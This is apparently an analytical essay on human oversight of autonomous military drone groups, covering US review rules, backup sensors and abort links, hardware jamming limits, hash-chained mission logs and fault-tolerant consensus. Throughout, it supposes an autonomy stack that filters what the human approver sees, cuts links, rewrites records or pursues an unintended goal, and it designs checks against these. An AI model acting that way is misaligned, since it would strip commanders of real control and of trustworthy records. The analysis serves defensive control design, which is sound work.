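Under the US directive, the example group could reach the battlefield without senior review. The sensor aircraft and the relay are unarmed, the jammers are probably exempt, and the strike aircraft are semi-autonomous because a person selects the targets. Yet one autonomy stack could decide what that person sees, when they are in contact, and which launcher the strike aircraft can reach. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous depends on the person's right to decide, so it may leave them with little real authority.

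CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, from detection to strike, as a weapon system. Reviewers could then examine the sensing software together with the weapon that relies on it. This would also remove an incentive for developers to put risky functions in unarmed aircraft.

The main objection is that reviewing every sensor and relay would be unworkable, because almost anything can contribute to a strike, including a weather station. If a force had 200 kinds of sensor, relay and supporting software and updated each one monthly, reviewing every update would mean 2,400 reviews a year. If each review took one person ten working days, the force would need about 110 full-time reviewers, and soldiers would have to wait for routine repairs to their cameras.

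The Pentagon, by contrast, is moving toward lighter review. Its September memorandum sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons and exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. The secretary issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Defenders of lighter review can point out that commanders already have to verify their targets, so they remain responsible for a bad strike even if a sensor was faulty.

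The objection is convincing for individual sensors, such as a camera that sends pictures to several independent users, but much weaker for a single program that controls the display, the jammers and the relay, because that program has far more influence. The Pentagon could require senior review whenever one program both shapes what the approver sees and controls the approver's link to the weapons. In the example group, that would mean one review instead of five for the unarmed aircraft, and another whenever an update changed how the program selects targets or weighs keeping contact against other work. Reviewers would still have to rely partly on tests, which may not show how the software will behave in the field.

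### A second sensor and a second link

Whatever the rules require, designers can reduce the stack's influence over the approver by providing evidence that the stack does not control. This evidence can come from a separate drone team, a satellite image or a soldier watching from a hill. The source needs its own operators and software, and a way to reach the approver without using the group's relay.

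Checking the stack's reports independently requires more aircraft and people, and many more if the aim is to catch rare omissions. If the stack leaves out one target in 20, an outside sensor would need to find 59 targets independently, for comparison with the stack's reports, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. If the stack leaves out one in 100, the sensor would need to find 299, which is more than it would find by watching a few places for one afternoon.

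Two sources may both miss a launcher under the same net, and when they disagree, that alone does not show which is right. An omission could be an ordinary error, so people have to compare the rate and pattern of omissions with what they would expect from the equipment.

The approver also needs a way to stop a strike when the relay fails. Each strike aircraft could carry a small radio that reaches the ground station directly or by satellite, with its receiver wired to the weapon's lock rather than to the mission software. The link only needs to carry short messages, such as an order to abort.

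This link adds weight, uses power and may reduce the aircraft's range, and its transmissions may reveal the aircraft. If it uses a commercial satellite network, it gives that network's owner leverage over the mission, as Russian forces found when SpaceX disconnected their Starlink terminals in February 2026. Its benefit depends on what causes the outages. If the relay and the separate link each fail 10% of the time, independently, both will be down 1% of the time. If half of each link's outages come from jamming that hits both at once, that figure rises to about 5%.

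An abort link does not correct a false picture. An approver who sees no reason to call off the attack won't use it.

### Network settings and the Army memo

The stack can also influence people through network settings, which determine who can see which data and the priority and route of each message. Designers can put a separate program or a network officer in charge of these settings. The stack could then request more capacity for a sensor, but it could not lower the priority of messages to the approver or remove someone's access.

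The US Army had a related problem with a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control, which gives units a shared network and a set of applications. The defence company Anduril led the team that built it, with Palantir among its partners. In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, which became public that October, the Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype a very high security risk. According to the memo, any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no adequate log of users' activity.

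Anduril replied that the memo's account of the programme was out of date. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and the Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. That explanation is plausible, since security reviews are meant to find faults in a prototype before soldiers depend on it. There were no public reports that anyone had misused the access.

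The memo is about human users, but poor access control would create the same problem with software. A planning program with an ordinary user's account could have read data it did not need, and the missing logs would have made it hard to find out later what it had read. If the account could also change data, the program might alter what other people saw.

Separating authority over the network makes the group slower to react. When an opponent jams a channel, the group may have to switch to another within seconds, too quickly for a network officer to approve each change. People can instead approve a list of channels and priorities beforehand and let the software choose among them. Even software that can't change any network setting can still block communications by flying the relay behind a hill, so limits on settings have to be combined with limits on where the relay may go or a required minimum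 amount of contact with people.

### Jamming limits and lost-link defaults

Jamming limits are most reliable when they are in the jammer's own control unit, where neither the stack nor a learned policy can change them. People would set the permitted frequencies, area, power and duration before the flight, and the unit would stop transmitting when any limit was reached. It would never allow jamming on the frequencies used for distress calls or the group's abort link.

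An opponent who discovers the jammer's limits can use the protected frequencies or wait for the permitted time to run out. Civilian and military users may share a band, so a rule that protects an airport may also protect a hostile drone. A limit on area requires an accurate position for the jammer, which is harder to get when satellite navigation is unreliable. The unit also can't recognise a mistaken target, so if its software takes a harmless transmitter for a radar, it will jam that transmitter as long as the frequency and place are both permitted.

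For strikes, the most important default is that losing the link never gives an aircraft permission it did not already have, so the stack could not gain new targets by cutting the link. This is stricter than the US directive because it would apply to fully autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, and the approver would have to name an individual target, with an expiry time, instead of a group.

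An opponent with a good jammer can exploit this default to prevent some strikes, including ones the approver would have wanted. A commander facing an attack by hundreds of drones may find this unacceptable and ask for an exception for defence against incoming weapons. The existing directive makes such an exception for some systems that an operator supervises. The default also cannot stop a strike that the approver has just allowed, which is why the separate abort link matters.

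### Records that reveal changes

People can investigate a bad strike only if they can trust the records of what the stack detected and did. A tamper-evident record makes later changes visible. The software calculates a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if anything in the entry changes. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of matching hashes from that point on.

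A stack that stored the whole chain could still rewrite every entry and recalculate the hashes. To guard against this, the group regularly sends the latest hash to a computer outside its control. Sending a common 32-byte hash every 10 seconds takes about 12 kilobytes an hour, which fits on a very narrow link. If the relay is out of contact, the stack could rewrite entries made since the last hash got through, so investigators should treat those entries with more caution.

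The record needs to include the route of each sensor aircraft, the observations behind each detection, the detections that the software did not send, and every change to the jamming plan and the relay's position. Raw video takes up most of the storage, and analysts need time to read the record. It also needs encryption, because an opponent who captures the aircraft may learn from it. The chain shows whether anyone changed an entry later, but not whether the entry was true when the software made it. For example, if the software recorded a launcher as a lorry, the chain would not reveal the error.

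MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon software teams that use AI must now record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This helps establish how a program was developed, but it does not create a record of what a drone group did on a mission.

### Agreement when an aircraft is faulty

The aircraft can also check each other's estimates. Suppose each one estimates the probability that a vehicle is a launcher and repeatedly averages its value with those of its neighbours until they all agree. One faulty aircraft that keeps sending 0.99 can pull the whole group's estimates towards 0.99.

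LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) worked out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* when a simple local filter prevents this. To tolerate F faulty nodes, each node ignores the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own. If fewer than F values are on one side, it ignores all the values on that side.

A node with a value of 0.30 might receive 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.99 from its neighbours. With F = 1, it drops 0.25 and 0.99 and averages its own value with the remaining two to get 0.35. Without the filter, it would have moved to 0.46.

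With this filter, the nodes that work properly are guaranteed to converge on a single value within the range of their starting values if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of nodes that share no members, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. The guarantee for one faulty node therefore requires a 3-robust network.

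A network with a cut node is at most 1-robust. In the example group, removing the relay splits the network into separate pieces. If two of these pieces are taken as the two groups, the relay is the only neighbour that any of their nodes can have outside its own group, so neither group has a node with two outside neighbours. This is true of the star and of the version in which the other seven aircraft can reach each other but the ground station can reach only the relay. In both cases, a ground station that used the filter with F = 1 would ignore the relay's value whenever it differed from its own, so it would never update its value.

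If all eight aircraft can communicate directly with each other, they form a 4-robust network, which is enough to tolerate one faulty aircraft. The ground station would need direct links to at least three aircraft to be included in this guarantee. Those links use power and limit where the aircraft can fly.

The theorem depends on the number of faulty nodes, so it helps with a broken sensor or a single aircraft that an opponent has taken over. If all eight aircraft run the same software stack and that stack has an unintended goal, all eight nodes are faulty and there is no honest majority.

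The filter can also discard a correct estimate. Suppose seven aircraft put the probability of a launcher at 0.10, and an eighth, which has seen under the camouflage net, puts it at 0.95. The seven ignore the eighth aircraft's estimate, which falls towards 0.10 as it averages in theirs. In a search, the group should record such a disagreement and send it to the approver with the picture.
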